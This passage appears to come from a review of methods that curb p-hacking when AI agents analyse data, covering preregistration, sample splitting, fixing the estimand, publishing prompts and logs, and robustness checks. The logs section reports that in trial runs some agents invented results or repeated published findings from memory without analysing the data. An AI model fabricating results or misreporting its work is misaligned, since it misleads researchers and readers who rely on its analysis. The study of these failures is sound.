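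A plan is most credible when the researchers could not have tried it out beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies this idea to research that uses a language model as an instrument, for example to label texts. Researchers finalise their procedure on current models, then commit to running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. This reduced p-hacking in the experiments, but four of the six models released later still allowed at least one configuration that counted as a hack.

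Similarly, an agent can explore one part of a dataset, and the researcher can run its final script once on a part it has never seen. In Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations with the smaller effect, the agents' scripts found a significant result on 68 percent of new datasets, compared with 49.5 percent for the replay correction on the original data. However, the new datasets were full-sized, and splitting one dataset leaves less data for both exploring and testing. Gunsilius and colleagues object that splitting restricts the agent's flexibility. The split also only works if the user doesn't go back and try again after a disappointing result.

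### Fixing the estimand

Stating the estimand first takes almost no effort, and it removes disagreements that come from people answering different questions, as when one analyst measures "trading volume" in dollars and another in shares. It does much less to reduce disagreements that come from the remaining analysis choices. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues, and in one version of Miao and colleagues' experiment, the AI analysts' results diverged even though the researchers had fixed the estimand.

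Fixing the estimand still helps both new methods. It makes an m-value easier to interpret, because every analysis in the collection then estimates the same thing. In the replay correction, it narrows the agent's options, so copies of the agent are more likely to choose the original analysis again.

### Publishing prompts and logs

Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should publish the prompts behind an AI-made analysis just as they publish code and data. A confirmatory prompt can change the conclusion without leaving a trace in the script, so a reader needs the prompt to know what the agent was told to do. Publishing the prompt, the model version and the settings would also let others run the replay correction.

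Logs record work that is missing from the final script. Gunsilius and colleagues found that 97.9 percent of the agents replaying the minimum-wage study ran an analysis before writing any script file. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor could use logs to check whether the reported numbers matched the code's output. In trial runs, some agents had invented their results and others had repeated the published findings on red cards from memory without analysing the data, problems that a reader of the final report could easily miss.

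A log is less useful for correcting a p-value, because it lists only what the agent tried on the data it saw. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and corrected for them, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its counts ranged from 6 to 194, and between 25 and 36 percent of the copies chose an analysis outside the original 26. The list therefore omitted analyses the agent might have reported, yet correcting for it still made the result nonsignificant. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053.

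The same problem appeared when there was a real effect. In 49 simulated datasets where GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis, 30 findings survived the agent's own corrections, compared with 39 under a correction for how often it selected that analysis. The agent made no correction in nine of the datasets, so similar evidence could lead to different conclusions depending on whether the agent corrected in a particular run.

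Logs also have gaps. GPT models return only summaries of their reasoning, so a log may omit much of the deliberation between results. An author can also publish the log of one session and leave out earlier ones. Journals could reduce this risk by running the agent themselves or by requiring authors to use a service that records every session.

Showing readers many alternative analyses, or poorly justified ones, can overwhelm them and hide meaningful effects, according to *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), which examines how people respond when they see the alternative paths in an agent's analysis. Readers would probably need an agent to read a log of hundreds of regressions, and nobody has shown that publishing logs leads reviewers to better decisions.

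### Letting someone else choose the alternatives

Authors usually choose their own robustness checks and then describe the results as similar. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) proposes reporting a number instead, the *robustness radius*. It is the smallest distance from the main estimate at which a statistical test cannot reject the hypothesis that every check's true value lies within that distance. If the bus study reported a saving of 4 minutes with a radius of 1, the data would be compatible with every check's true saving being between 3 and 5 minutes. With a radius above 4, that range would include zero.

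The radius is more precise than calling results "similar", but it depends on which checks the author reports. An author who reports only checks that agree with the main result will get a small radius. Noisy checks can also shrink it, because a test with little data rarely rejects anything.

Having an outsider choose the checks deals with this more directly, as when the agents in *When AI Analysts Disagree* tested the assurances in the ten management papers. For their study of 324 finance papers, Gao and Xiao added rules to keep the agents from steering towards a result. Agents that rebuilt or reviewed the data could not test the treatment's effect on any outcome. As in the management study, an agent fixed the list of alternatives before any agent estimated one. No agent could read published critiques of the paper it was analysing, and a script checked the files from each step.

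On average, 25 percent of the specifications preserved a paper's claim. The figure was 41 percent for papers whose main estimate the agents had reproduced and 14 percent for the rest, where errors in rebuilding the data may have lowered the result.

These rules prevent an outsider from choosing alternatives based on their results, but they don't guarantee good alternatives. The two AI models that rated options for the management papers often disagreed about which were valid. Publishing the list of alternatives before anyone runs them would let the authors object to unsuitable ones while nobody knows the results.
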